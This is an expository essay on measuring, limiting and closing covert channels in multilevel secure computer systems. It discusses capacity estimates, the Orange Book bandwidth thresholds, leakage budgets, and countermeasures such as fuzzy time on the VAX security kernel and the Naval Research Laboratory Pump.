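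*An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) analyses a small example in which a server takes jobs alternately from a High queue and a Low queue. Each job lasts one unit of time. Low submits a job and times it. If High submits nothing, the job takes one unit and Low reads a 0. If High also submits a job, Low waits two units and reads a 1. Without noise, this is the channel whose capacity was calculated above as 0.694 bits per unit of time.

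Now suppose that an innocent High program also uses the server, and that its jobs spoil one in ten of the 0s that the Trojan horse tries to send. When a 0 is spoiled, Low waits two units and reads a 1 by mistake. The 1s still arrive correctly, since Low waits two units for them anyway. The Trojan horse now sends the most information per unit of time by attempting a 0 about 55% of the time. On average, each use of the channel conveys 0.742 bit and takes 1.505 units, so the capacity is 0.493 bit per unit, 29% less than without the interference.

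Moskowitz and colleagues also found a shortcut that avoids searching for the best mix. Let p be the probability that a 0 arrives correctly, q = 1 − p, and let the two symbols take times t₁ and t₂. The capacity is log₂ x, where x is the positive root of

1 = k·x^(−t₁) + x^(−t₂), with k = p·q^(q/p).

In the example, k is 0.697 and x is 1.407. With no noise, k is 1 and the equation is Shannon's.

The amount of noise depends on what Low knows about the other users' actions. Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* describes a machine with a single stored bit that any user can flip or read. High flips it to send a 1. If the other users are as likely to flip it an odd number of times as an even number, and Low knows nothing about what they did, Low learns nothing about High and the capacity is zero. If Low knows or controls all the other flips, the capacity is one bit per use. If there is a 10% chance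 that the others have flipped the bit an odd number of times, the capacity is 0.531 bits per use.

Noninterference is the condition that Low's outputs would be the same if High had never done anything. Millen proved that a system that meets this condition has zero capacity, provided that High's inputs are independent of everyone else's. But a system with zero capacity can still violate noninterference. The stored bit, for example, violates it but may carry no information when there are many unpredictable users. Noninterference is the stricter test because it in effect allows for the possibility that Low knows what all the other users are doing.

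### Choices that change the estimate

Developers could get very different figures for the same channel depending on what they assumed. Gligor recommends assuming that only the sender and receiver are running. Tsai and Gligor had found that other processes could cut the rate of a typical channel by up to about 75%, but developers cannot count on this reduction because it depends on the machine and its load. A Trojan horse might also wait until few other processes are running. Noise that the system adds on purpose does not have this problem, because it remains when other users are inactive.

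A developer also has to choose which operations to time. In most Unix systems, between ten and forty operations can alter or reveal a typical channel variable, and the estimate should use the fastest ones that work in the actual scenario. In *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*, Shieh (1999) reports that on Trusted Xenix, the later name of Secure Xenix, the file-resizing operation "chsize" takes 0.4 milliseconds to expand a file and 420 to shrink it. Only shrinking frees disk space, so a channel that signals through the number of free disk blocks cannot use the fast version. An underestimate leaves a fast channel in place, but a developer who used 0.4 by mistake would greatly overestimate the channel and might slow the system down unnecessarily.

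The time for a process switch is hard to measure because other processes may run in between and each switch changes the conditions for the next. Gligor advises measuring with almost no other processes running, repeating the measurement perhaps a hundred thousand times, and taking the smallest value. Other evaluators must be able to repeat all the measurements so that they can check the result.

The result also applies to only one hardware configuration. It depends on the speed of the disk, memory and processor, and on whether there is a cache. It also depends on the amount of memory, because a machine with little memory spends more time moving data to and from disk, which makes its operations seem slower. Capacity is inversely proportional to the time the steps take, so if every step in the inode-table channel took a tenth as long, the channel would carry 476 bits per second with no change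 to the software. A developer therefore has to record the configuration with each figure and repeat the measurements on new hardware.

Synchronization is harder to deal with. High must change the variable and Low must read it in strict alternation, and coordinating these turns takes time. Gligor treats this delay as negligible, reasoning that the sender and receiver agree on their scheme privately and an evaluator cannot predict it. Wang and Lee, in *Capacity estimation of non-synchronous covert channels*, argue that covert channels are generally not synchronized and that the delay is not negligible. If they are right, the traditional figures overstate what an attacker would achieve, though they still serve as upper limits.

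The rates in Shieh's experiments were also lower than the estimates, which Shieh attributes to other users' load and to noise. For many channels that use up a resource, the test program could not send any string of bits. Once the resource ran out, the machine became so slow that no information could pass within a second. For these channels, Shieh suggests measuring only how long an operation takes to return the error and treating the result as an upper bound. The inode table is one of these channels, so 47.63 bits per second may be well above what a real Trojan horse could achieve.

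These assumptions favour the sender, which makes sense when the sender is a Trojan horse whose author may have worked hard on the code. A domain-restricted AI has no such sender. The capacity of a query would still be an upper limit on what the AI can learn about people from it, but the AI might learn far less.

### Larger symbols and combined channels

Two habits of the period pushed estimates down instead of up: assuming that High sends one bit per round, and analysing each channel separately.

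Some channels can carry several bits in a round. For example, many systems number new processes consecutively, so Low can start two processes at different times and learn from the gap between their numbers how many processes High started in between. High can send three bits by starting zero to seven processes. Shieh calls this an infinite-state channel because only the system's own limits cap the count, and a two-state model does not describe it.

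Sending more bits per round can lower the rate, because sending n bits can require up to 2^n − 1 new processes. Suppose the rest of the round takes 50 times as long as starting one process. By Shieh's formula, the best choice is four or five bits per round, which gives slightly more than three times the rate of a one-bit scheme. If the rest of the round takes 500 times as long, the best choice is seven bits, which gives about 5.6 times the one-bit rate. The formula somewhat underestimates the achievable rate because it assumes every message takes as long as the one with the largest count. If each message takes only the time for its own count and High uses small counts more often, Shannon's equation gives 4.2 times the one-bit rate in the first case.

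A Trojan horse can also use several channels at once. In serial aggregation, High sets several variables before handing over to Low, so one pair of process switches serves them all. This helps most when the switches take much longer than the operations. In parallel aggregation, a single operation changes or reveals several variables. To account roughly for both, Gligor sets the switching time to zero and, for parallel channels, adds up the individual rates. For the inode table, removing the switches cuts the average time in the simple formula from 21.15 to 15.15 milliseconds and raises the rate from 47 to 66 bits per second.

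Adding up the rates can overstate the total when the variables depend on one another. Shieh gives the example of "creat", the Unix operation that makes a new file. It checks in turn for a free file record on the disk, a lock on the file, and a free entry in the table of open files. It stops at the first failure and returns an error that shows which check failed. Low therefore sees either success or one of three errors. If all four results take the same time, one call conveys log₂ 4 = 2 bits, whereas three independent variables would have conveyed 3 bits. In general, N variables checked in sequence give log₂(N + 1) bits per call.

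The Orange Book did not include combined channels in either its requirements or its guideline for developers. Gligor advised developers to consider them anyway, particularly when assessing the threat at a given site. Otherwise, a system's documentation could list a dozen slow channels without showing how much a Trojan horse could leak by using them all.

### Channels that run out

Capacity is a long-run rate, so it applies only to channels that High can keep using indefinitely. Gligor calls a channel transient if it transfers a fixed amount of data and then disappears. For example, if a system issues serial numbers from a limited stock and never reuses them, High can signal by taking numbers or leaving them, but the channel ends when the stock runs out.

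A transient channel, which leaks a fixed number of bits and then closes, has a capacity of zero by definition, because its average rate approaches zero over time. Moskowitz and Kang describe one that transmits 100 bits perfectly in the first tick of the clock and only noise from then on. Gligor advised developers to analyse a transient channel if it could leak a large volume of data. But volume may be a poor guide, because even a small leak can expose a short secret. Despite the channel's zero capacity, those 100 bits would have been more than enough to leak a 56-bit key for the Data Encryption Standard, the US government's standard cipher at the time. The useful measure of a transient channel is the total number of bits it can release before it closes.

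## Setting a tolerable limit

Once developers know the capacity of each channel, someone has to decide which channels are slow enough to leave in place. The Orange Book's guideline on covert channels suggests three thresholds for this decision, and each applies to one channel at a time.

### The three thresholds

Under the Orange Book guideline, a covert channel's bandwidth is "high" if it exceeds 100 bits per second, and a system that handles classified data should not contain such a channel. A channel with a maximum rate below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most environments. Wherever possible, the trusted computing base (TCB) should also be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bit per second.

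The figure of 100 comes from the speed at which many computer terminals of the time ran, which was about that rate. The Department of Defense thought it inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally output it.

The other two figures reflect the effect of security measures on performance. Every multilevel system has some slow channels deep in its design, and slowing a channel past a certain point often slows the system for its legitimate users too, so the guideline lets developers stop at 1 bit per second. It assumes that auditing doesn't slow the system in this way, so it recommends auditing channels down to a tenth of that rate. Auditing also helps with channels that developers cannot get below 1 bit per second, because administrators can take action against people they see using them.

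The idea of auditing covert channels that were impractical to remove was older than the guideline. Schafer's *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* quotes a 1979 report by Grace Nibaldi of MITRE, a nonprofit research company. Nibaldi proposed auditing storage channels because removing them might prevent a system from sharing its resources most efficiently. Around the same time, researchers had come to accept that processes that manage shared resources could always serve as covert channels, even when they worked exactly as specified. According to Schafer, this was one reason people stopped calling such systems "secure" and began calling them "trusted".

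Developers and evaluators interpreted the guideline as imposing different duties. The table compares the guideline with Loepere's memo for the Multics developers and with the summary in Gligor's guide.

| Maximum rate (bits per second) | Guideline | Multics memo, 1984 | 1993 guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | Should not be present | Remove or slow | Remove if possible; otherwise slow to 1 if possible, and audit |
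| 10 to 100 | Auditable where possible | Remove, slow or audit | Same as above |
| 1 to 10 | Auditable where possible | Remove, slow, audit or document | Same as above |
| 0.1 to 1 | Acceptable in most environments; auditable where possible | Ignore | Remove if possible; otherwise audit |
| Under 0.1 | Acceptable in most environments | Ignore | Ignore |

The readings differ enough that the Multics developers could ignore a channel of half a bit per second, while Gligor would have had them try to remove it. Proctor and Neumann went further in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* and described these recommendations as binding, writing that a B2 design "must avoid" every storage channel above 1 bit per second.

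Gligor conceded that no specific policy justified the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. Their only basis was that handling covert channels may reduce performance and that 1 bit per second is acceptable in most environments, and the second reason mostly restates the limit.

Millen traced the threshold of 100 bits per second for "high" bandwidth to the speed of a teletype, the ASR-33, which had almost disappeared by 1999. By then, researchers also knew of hardware channels that carried thousands of bits per second and were nearly unavoidable. *Air-Gap Covert Channels* (Carrara, 2016) points out that modern devices output gigabits per second. If "high" still meant the speed of a common device, the threshold would have risen about ten-million-fold, although a password is not much longer than it was in 1983. Millen's own test was a 512-bit encryption key, which a channel at the guideline's limit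 of 1 bit per second would leak in eight and a half minutes.

### Fitting the limit to the secret

Gligor argued that nobody can choose a sensible limit without knowing what information a system will hold and who might want it. Developers and evaluators do not know this because they work on a product before anyone installs it. Gligor therefore left the choice to accreditors, the officials who approve a system for use at a particular site. Two examples in the guide give limits that differ by a factor of five million.

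In one example, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops. Each image has 512 × 512 pixels of 8 bits, or about 2.1 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" threshold, takes about three and a half minutes to leak one image. In an hour it leaks at most 18, less than 0.2% of the collection. A Trojan horse that has to run for hours is also likely to show up in the audit records. Gligor called the threat negligible and would have raised the lower limit, below which a channel needs no auditing, from 0.1 to 10,000 bits per second or more.

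In the other example, programs use 64-bit encryption keys that each last for an eight-hour login session. The system may encrypt the keys in storage, but programs need them unencrypted. A channel of 0.1 bit per second leaks a key in 640 seconds, just under 11 minutes, and the key then stays exposed for the rest of the session. Such a short leak might also escape an audit. To make the leak last the full eight hours, the channel must carry no more than 64 bits in 28,800 seconds, or about 0.0022 bit per second, and Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002.

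Both examples divide the amount of information whose loss would matter by how long it must stay secret. Those two numbers are hard to choose, and both examples are open to objection.

The satellite case assumes that all the images are about equally valuable. A Trojan horse that can recognize the one important image needs only three and a half minutes to leak it, and at the same rate the entire collection would leak in 24 days. Gligor recognized that information about where the images came from might be more sensitive, and suggested that trusted software might have to process it separately. The reasoning about audits is also inconsistent. The channel seems tolerable partly because an audit would probably catch it, but raising the lower limit to 10,000 bits per second removes the duty to make it auditable.

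The limit for the key is probably too high. Each leaked bit halves the number of keys left to try. After six hours at 0.002 bit per second, Low's author has 43 of the 64 bits, which leaves about two million possible keys, and a computer could quickly test them all against a captured message. The key may also be useful after the session ends, because anyone who recorded the encrypted messages can still read them with it. The relevant period is then however long the messages must stay secret, which could be years.

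Gligor also considered the range of classifications a system holds. On a B2 system with only Secret and Top Secret data, where nothing can leak below Secret, channels of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be acceptable, but the same rate may be unacceptable on an A1 system with a wider range. Some channels are also harder to use than their capacity suggests. A processor-scheduling channel might carry 5 to 300 bits per second, compared with less than one for the directory channel described earlier. Gligor still thought the scheduling channel much less likely to be used in practice, because a Trojan horse has little control over the scheduler and has to cope with interference from other programs.

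The Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book, also has no general threshold. According to Carrara, each product has its own security requirements, and evaluators confirm the developer's covert channel analysis and, at the higher levels, do some checks of their own. Carrara also cites John McHugh's view that a channel is harmful only if it can carry a "useful quantity of information". Setting the limit case by case is more sensible than applying one based on teletype speed to every system, but a buyer can no longer learn from the rating alone how much a system may leak.

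### Short messages

Gligor's limits are still rates, and a rate can be misleading when the secret is short. Moskowitz and Kang describe a noiseless channel with two symbols that becomes slower each time High uses it. Sending the first symbol takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and so on. After n symbols, High has sent n bits in

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 ticks.

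Sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks, so the average rate is n / (2^n − 1). This approaches zero as n grows, so the channel's capacity is zero, but it still delivers any 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks.

Suppose a tick lasts one millisecond. A four-digit code, which needs 14 bits, would leak in 16 seconds, a 20-bit message in 17 minutes, a 33-bit message in 99 days, and a 64-bit key in 585 million years. The channel would pass a limit on capacity in every case, which is reasonable for the key but disastrous for the four-digit code.

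Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" to supplement capacity. It describes the leakage a system's owners will tolerate by the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to get out, and its fidelity, or accuracy on arrival. Moskowitz and Kang recommended no values and gave no formula for combining the three. As Carrara reads it, the owners set an allowable length, time and fidelity, and a channel that violates them breaches security. For Gligor's key, the criterion might rule out any channel that can deliver 64 bits within eight hours accurately enough to recover the key.

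The three quantities have to be considered together because an attacker can trade one for another. Proctor and Neumann describe a channel that carries one signal every thousand seconds, with three out of four signals arriving correctly. A spy with a yes-or-no question gets an unreliable answer after about 17 minutes. If the Trojan horse keeps repeating the answer and the spy accepts the version that arrives more often, the spy can be 99% sure after about five hours. A criterion based only on the first 17 minutes would make the channel look much safer than it is.

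How much fidelity matters depends on the secret. A picture is still recognizable with a few wrong pixels, but a key with one wrong bit is useless until the bit is corrected. An attacker can often correct it, so a little noise protects a key less than one might expect. If each bit of a 64-bit key has a 1% chance of arriving wrong, the whole key arrives intact 53% of the time. In another 34% of cases exactly one bit is wrong, and the attacker can find it by flipping each of the 64 bits in turn.

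Moskowitz and Kang wanted owners to be able to tighten the small message criterion when more sensitive data arrived, and to set different levels for High data and even more critical data. They also insisted on keeping the capacity analysis, because the criterion does not show how much a channel could leak over a long time.

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* (Carrara and Adams, 2016) used this idea to divide systems into two kinds. A continuous-source system produces sensitive information at a high rate, and each piece soon stops mattering, for instance because the owner publishes it. A leak from such a system does harm only if it is fast enough to deliver useful information before it is out of date. In a fixed-source system, such as one whose safety depends on a signing key, leaking a certain number of bits does the harm, whether it takes a minute or a month.

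For continuous-source systems, Carrara recommends measuring capacity and setting a maximum rate. For fixed-source systems, Carrara recommends the small message criterion together with auditing. The measure is then "steganographic capacity", the amount that High can send before the chance of detection reaches a chosen level. In several mathematical models, this amount grows only with the square root of the number of times High uses the channel, so using it a hundred times as often would let High send only about ten times as much at the same risk of detection. This capacity assumes that someone is watching the channel with a good detector.

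The distinction is useful, but it seems to apply better to individual secrets than to whole systems. Gligor's satellite system holds a large collection of images, of which a slow channel could leak only a small fraction. It may also hold a short description of where the images came from, which the same channel could leak in a second. One system can therefore need both kinds of limit.

### Whether any leak is tolerable

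In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann rejected the search for an acceptable rate and argued that most installations that need a multilevel system should tolerate no covert channels at all. Slowing a channel only makes a spy wait longer for an answer than a legitimate user would, and they found it hard to believe that many security officers care how quickly a secret gets out but not whether it does. Even a channel so noisy that it leaks a millionth of a bit per second can answer a yes-or-no question in about twelve days.

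They also criticized the habits the guideline had encouraged. Developers often left timing channels in place because removing them would have made the system impractical. This is a sound security decision only if a channel that is too hard for a developer to remove is also too hard for a spy to use, an assumption Proctor and Neumann called clearly fallacious. They suspected that developers had come to treat the security policy as an ideal rather than a requirement.

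They allowed several exceptions:

- Everyone who uses the system has clearance for all the data in it, so a spy among them can read the data directly.
- The installation has no Trojan horses. To be confident of this, trained people would have to check every program and every change, and the system could have no compilers or other tools that create new programs.
- The data are tactical and stop being secret before a slow channel can release them.
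- The owners can put a price on the data, and exploiting the channel would cost a thief more than the data are worth, or a system without channels would cost the owners too much. Proctor and Neumann thought it foolish, and perhaps illegal, to price national security secrets in this way.

The exception for systems without Trojan horses does not cover every channel. Low users may be able to tell how busy High is by noticing that the machine has slowed down, without any program sending them anything. If High's workload is secret, this channel is intolerable even on a system without Trojan horses.

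The main reply to Proctor and Neumann was that removing every covert channel conflicts with a system's other requirements. Moskowitz and Kang held that, for this reason, practical high-assurance systems can never be completely free of them. For example, a Low program that sends data up to High needs to know that the data arrived, but High can signal to Low by varying when it acknowledges receipt. Removing the acknowledgement closes this channel, but then data may be lost in a crash without Low finding out.

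Moskowitz and Kang also showed how limiting a covert channel can disrupt honest use of a database that keeps copies of Low's data at higher levels. When Low tries to change an item, every user with a copy votes, and a single refusal cancels the change. High can send a 1 by refusing and a 0 by agreeing. The system can disrupt this signal by raising the chance that other users refuse, but honest changes then fail more often too. By Moskowitz and Kang's formulas, if there are 13 other users and each refuses 10% of the time, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.15 bit per attempt, and an honest Low user needs about five attempts to make one change. If each refuses 30% of the time, the channel still carries 0.005 bit per attempt, but an honest change takes 211 attempts on average, which makes the database almost unusable.

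This argument is strongest against adding noise to a badly designed system, whereas Proctor and Neumann proposed a different design. They agreed that a general-purpose processor shared among levels could not be both practical and secure, so they proposed giving each level its own processors and sharing only specially designed disk drives and network connections. Millen reports that nobody ever built their system, probably because no sponsor "wanted to give up the comforting cliche that it couldn't be done". What it would take to allow no leaks therefore remained a matter of opinion.

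In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Millen objected to zero tolerance on different grounds. Definitions of security such as noninterference treat even a fraction of a bit as too much. Millen thought the practical question was whether someone could set up a channel that works repeatedly and yields a large or unlimited amount of information. Millen added that information in Shannon's sense may not be useful to the person who gets it.

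Proctor and Neumann were right that no rate protects a short secret that must stay secret forever, but some rates are still worse than others. In eight hours, a channel of a millionth of a bit per second leaks about 0.03 bit, which is almost no help in guessing a 64-bit session key. Proctor and Neumann already accept this reasoning in their exception for tactical data. For a secret that does not expire, the only useful limit is on the total amount leaked, which is close to what Millen was asking about.

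### From a rate to a total

Singling out one living person takes about 33 bits, because 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, slightly more than the world's population. If High and Low have the same numbered list of everyone alive, High can identify someone by sending that person's number. At 0.1 bit per second, sending it takes five and a half minutes. The table gives the times for this and other secrets at several limits.

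| Secret | Bits | At 100 bits/s | At 1 bit/s | At 0.1 bit/s | At 0.002 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Identity of one living person | 33 | 0.3 seconds | 33 seconds | 5.5 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| Gligor's session key | 64 | 0.6 seconds | 64 seconds | 11 minutes | 8.9 hours |
| Millen's encryption key | 512 | 5 seconds | 8.5 minutes | 85 minutes | 3 days |
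| One satellite image | 2.1 million | 5.8 hours | 24 days | 243 days | 33 years |

The guideline's lowest threshold protects the image reasonably well but gives very little protection to anything else in the table. Protection can be weaker still if Low already knows something about the secret. For example, if Low knows that the person lives in a particular town of 10,000 people, 14 bits are enough to identify them, and High can send those in 140 seconds at 0.1 bit per second.

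A rate that looks negligible also adds up over time. A channel of 0.1 bit per second can carry about 3.2 million bits in a year, enough to identify some 95,000 people or to send about 390,000 characters of plain text, roughly the length of a novel. A dozen channels of 0.09 bit per second, each below the threshold for auditing, could together leak more than ten times as much.

The alternative is a leakage budget, a cap on the total number of bits that may cross a boundary over a stated period. A budget of 64 bits per eight-hour session allows the same average rate as Gligor's limit for the key, but High could send all 64 bits in the first second. With the rate limit, sending them would take High the whole session, though it could start again in the next one and continue indefinitely. To protect a key, the budget has to be well below 64 bits, so that an attacker still has too many possibilities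 to try.

The period matters as much as the number of bits. A budget of 33 bits a month still allows High to identify one person every month. If the secret expires, as a session key may, the budget can reset with each new secret. If the secret does not expire, or if the receiver keeps what it learns, as an AI might with information about people, the budget has to cover the receiver's entire lifetime.

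A budget is also harder to enforce than a rate. Developers can limit a covert channel's rate by adding a delay, but to enforce a budget, the TCB has to keep a running count of the bits sent and close the channel when the budget runs out. It cannot distinguish a signal from ordinary use, so it has to count every use as if it carried the maximum number of bits. In the directory channel, each attempt to remove a directory can carry up to one bit, so a budget of 33 bits a year would allow Low only 33 attempts a year, even if no Trojan horse was present.

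## Closing or slowing a channel

If a channel exceeds the tolerable limit, developers can remove it or slow it down. Removal is stronger because it protects a secret of any length and doesn't depend on an estimate of the channel's capacity. But it usually makes the system less efficient, so developers have often settled for a slower channel.

### Removing the cause

Sometimes changing one feature is enough to close or slow a channel. In Lampson's example, a program leaks information through the bill for its computer use by varying how heavily it uses the machine. Gligor suggests either setting the same fixed limits on everyone's use or keeping separate accounts for each security level, and expects neither to cause much practical trouble.

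Channels that arise from reading lower-level data are harder to fix. A program normally locks a record before reading it, so that the record can't change halfway through. If a High process locks a Low record, Low processes can detect that High is reading it. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes an alternative in which High reads without a lock, checks whether any Low process wrote to the record in the meantime, and starts again if one did. This delays only High, but if the record is long and Low keeps changing it, High may try for a long time without getting a consistent copy.

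Many channels exist because High and Low draw on the same limited resource. If each level has its own fixed share, High cannot use up Low's. Gligor reports that Unix can divide the names of its message queues among levels without significantly slowing down. Dividing memory or the kernel's tables is less efficient, because one level may run short while another level's share goes unused.

Security levels can take turns using a memory bus, which carries data between the processors and memory, even though the bus can't be divided among them. Gligor proposes a mode for multiprocessor machines in which only processes at the same level run at the same time. If the processes waiting on a four-processor machine all have different levels, three processors sit idle. Gligor therefore suggests letting administrators turn the mode on and off, and exempting trusted programs that have been shown not to exploit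 the channel.

### Sharing without sending a signal

Proctor and Neumann compared four ways to allocate a resource among levels, using processor time as their main example. Dynamic allocation, the most efficient method, gives the processor to whichever level needs it, but this creates the channel described earlier, in which Low detects when High is running.

Static allocation gives each level fixed slots in a repeating schedule. If Low has nothing to do in its slot, the processor stays idle even when High has work waiting. Mantel and Sudbrock (2007) point out that fixed slots also leave channels through interrupts, the signals devices send to the processor when they need it to respond. For example, High can start a disk operation that will finish during Low's slot, and Low then loses a little time while the system handles the interrupt.

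Delayed allocation lets High use processor time that Low doesn't need without revealing High's activity to Low. The system divides time into equal slices and gives each slice to the lowest level that has a process ready when the slice begins. If a Low process becomes ready in the middle of a slice, it waits for the next one whether High is running or the processor is idle, so the wait reveals nothing about High. Information about how busy Low is does reach High, but the policy allows information to flow upward. The waiting wastes some processor time, and a busy Low can keep High from running at all. Proctor and Neumann hold that any guarantee of time for High would either require more resources or create a covert channel.

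Manual allocation changes each level's share only in response to events a Trojan horse cannot fake, such as a person logging in over a protected connection to the TCB. If six of the eight people logged in are working at Low, Low might get three quarters of the processor time. This works well when people sit at terminals, but a job that runs overnight would get no time unless the operators reserved some. If the number of High users is secret, the system has to leave them out when it calculates Low's share.

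For the shared disk drive in their proposed system, Proctor and Neumann combined manual and delayed allocation. An operator assigns each part of the disk to a level and sets a schedule of time periods. In each period the drive serves one level first, and higher levels can use any time left over. The drive's arm must finish every period in a fixed position, or the next user could work out where it had been from the first delay. The drive therefore rejects any request it cannot complete in time to move the arm back. These rules can cause long waits, so each level would keep most of its data on its own disks and use the shared drive only for copies higher levels need to read.

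A more extreme design uses completely separate computers and has people carry data from one to another. Those computers have no covert channels between them, but Proctor and Neumann warned that the manual procedures could become so complicated that accidental leaks would be frequent and deliberate ones easy to arrange.

### Random numbers and extra processes

Randomness can slow some channels with almost no effect on performance. Gligor puts the rate of the channel through consecutive process numbers at 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. If the TCB instead picks unused numbers at random, the rate can become negligible. The range of numbers must be large, because if only a few are available, Low can still learn something from which ones are taken.

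Developers can also run extra processes that run between the sender and the receiver and change the channel's variable at random. Like other users' processes, these reduce the channel's bandwidth by at most about 75%, and they slow down everyone else. A 75% cut would leave the inode-table channel, in which High signals by filling the kernel's table of files in use, at about 12 bits per second.

### Delays on error messages

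If a channel works by using up a resource, the TCB can slow it by delaying only the error that Low gets when the resource has run out. Honest programs rarely encounter that error, so this slows them less than a broader delay would.

Tsai and Gligor's simple formula overestimates how much such a delay slows a channel. Suppose developers want to cut the inode-table channel, where an error means 1, from 47.6 bits per second to 1 bit per second. By the simple formula, delaying each error by about 2 seconds is enough. But a Trojan horse can respond by sending 1s less often. By Millen's method, the channel would still carry about 2.5 bits per second with that delay, and cutting it to 1 bit per second would take a delay of about 6.3 seconds. An honest user who found the table full would also wait that long for the error.

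Developers also have to decide where in the code to put the delay. In an example from Gligor, five operations can reach a status variable in Unix's file records by nine paths through the code. Delays in three internal functions cover all nine paths. However, many operations share those functions, so the delay has to be long enough for the fastest, which is longer than the slower ones need. Developers can instead set a delay for each operation, but this takes more code, and there may be no way to tell in an operation's outer layers which channel is in use. For example, "creat" returns the same error whether the inode table or the table of open files is full, so a delay at that level has to suit both channels.

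Gligor recommends making the delays adjustable so that administrators can see how much each one slows the system and lengthen them when installing the same software on a faster machine. For channels such as process numbers, Gligor advises against delays if assigning the numbers randomly is enough. Starting a process is an ordinary event, not an error, so a delay would slow normal work.

### Fuzzy time on the VAX security kernel

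Some hardware channels were too fast for these methods. In 1991, Hu described this problem in Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX security kernel, which let several operating systems share one computer as if each had its own. Digital designed the kernel to meet class A1 requirements. The processors shared a memory bus, and High could send a 1 by flooding the bus with requests for a millisecond or a 0 by making none. Low made requests constantly and counted how many went through each millisecond. This channel carried more than 1,000 bits per second, over ten times the Orange Book guideline's threshold for "high" bandwidth.

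Hu wanted to use ordinary hardware, which ruled out a special bus. Low could read the signal only by comparing its progress on the bus with some other clock, so Hu made every available clock inaccurate, a technique called fuzzy time.

Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* explains how this worked. A program can tell the time from the system clock or from any event that happens independently of the program, such as a timer interrupt, the end of a disk operation or the arrival of data. The kernel held back these events and released them together at the next tick of a "fuzzy" clock, which ticked at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. It also updated the system clock only at these ticks and rounded it to the nearest tenth of a second.

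Low could now take only about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. High could try to compensate by using more levels of bus traffic, but doubling the number of levels adds only one bit to each reading. Each processor also had its own fuzzy clock, so High couldn't detect when Low's readings began and ended.

Hu reported that the channel now carried less than ten bits per second. As Gray points out, this was the speed of an attack that Digital's own team had written and tested. The channel's capacity was therefore at least that high, and a better attack might be faster. Neither Hu nor Gray could calculate the capacity, because the result of each reading depends on when the previous tick came, so an analyst has to consider whole sequences of signals. In a tenth of a second, High can send any of 2^100 sequences, far too many for a computer to search for the mix that carries the most information.

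Trostle (1993) modelled an operating system with fuzzy time and found a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second, or about one bit every 20 milliseconds. That channel may not have been the bus channel that Digital's team tested, but it suggests that the kernel as a whole could leak at least five times as fast as their result implied. Trostle's proposed countermeasures included redesigning the scheduler.

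Fuzzy time took only 5 to 6% of processor time in tests with several programs running, according to a retrospective by the kernel's designers that Gray quotes. Gligor considered this low enough for systems where speed matters. But the figure doesn't measure how long users waited for a reply. The kernel held each disk request until one tick and the answer until another, which probably slowed databases noticeably, though Gray found no measurements of this. Programs that control machinery in real time may need an accurate clock and so be unable to use fuzzy time.

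Fuzzy time had two other weaknesses. It depended on High not seeing changes in Low's memory immediately, because otherwise Low could signal its ticks to High and restore the synchronization. It also used more than 1,400 random bits per second, so the designers accepted a lower-quality random number generator. An attacker who could predict the generator's output would undo much of the protection.

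The idea returned with cloud computing, where different customers' virtual machines share a processor's cache. *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) examined whether a modern system could also do without precise clocks, even though its processors let programs read a cycle counter. Web browsers later made their clocks less precise for similar reasons. But finding every clock is hard. For example, a script on a web page can measure milliseconds by checking which subtitle a video is displaying.

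### A trade-off that can be calculated

Gray thought fuzzy time was an excellent idea but wanted a method whose effect designers could calculate. Gray's method, "probabilistic partitioning", uses an accurate central clock that ticks every 10 milliseconds. At each tick, a random bit puts the bus into one of two modes. In shared mode, processors compete for the bus as usual, and High can signal to Low. In partitioned mode, each processor has a fixed turn, so High's traffic has no effect on Low.

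Gray assumed that High could produce 100 levels of traffic that Low could tell apart. Each tick in shared mode can then carry up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. When the mode varies, Low can't be sure whether a small count means High sent a signal or the bus was partitioned. The capacity is almost exactly proportional to the share of ticks in shared mode. The table applies Gray's formulas to a machine with four processors.

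| Ticks in shared mode | Capacity (bits per second) | Most of the bus that one processor can use |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 664 | 100% |
| 50% | 331 | 63% |
| 10% | 66 | 33% |
| 1.5% | 10 | 26% |
| 0% | 0 | 25% |

To slow the channel to 10 bits per second, designers would have to give up nearly all the benefit of sharing the bus. They might as well then partition it permanently, which would close the channel. The method also needs special hardware and slows only the bus channel, whereas fuzzy time slows every channel that depends on a clock. However, this method sets a real upper limit on the channel's speed for a given number of traffic levels, and it leaves programs with a fairly accurate clock.

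### The Pump

Partitioning does not close the channel through High's acknowledgements of data that Low sends up. Moskowitz and Kang use a payroll system to show why Low may need these acknowledgements. A Low program asks a High program to pay the staff and then resets the Low record of hours worked. If it resets the record too early, the High program may read zero hours. To avoid waiting for an acknowledgement, the system can keep old versions of the record for High to read, but it has to delete them eventually.

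*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes a device, designed at the Naval Research Laboratory, that keeps the acknowledgements but makes their timing much less informative. An ordinary link stores messages in a buffer until High is ready for them, and Low gets an acknowledgement as soon as its message is in the buffer. The timing reveals nothing about High until the buffer is full. Low must then wait for High to remove a message, so High controls when the next acknowledgement arrives.

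If High chooses between waiting one unit of time and waiting two, the channel is the noiseless one analysed earlier, with a capacity of 0.694 bit per unit. If High can also wait three units, four units and so on, the capacity rises towards 1 bit per unit. The unit cannot be shorter than the overhead, which is the fixed time it takes to exchange a message and an acknowledgement with Low. An overhead of O seconds therefore limits the capacity to at most 1/O bits per second, or 1,000 bits per second for an overhead of one millisecond.

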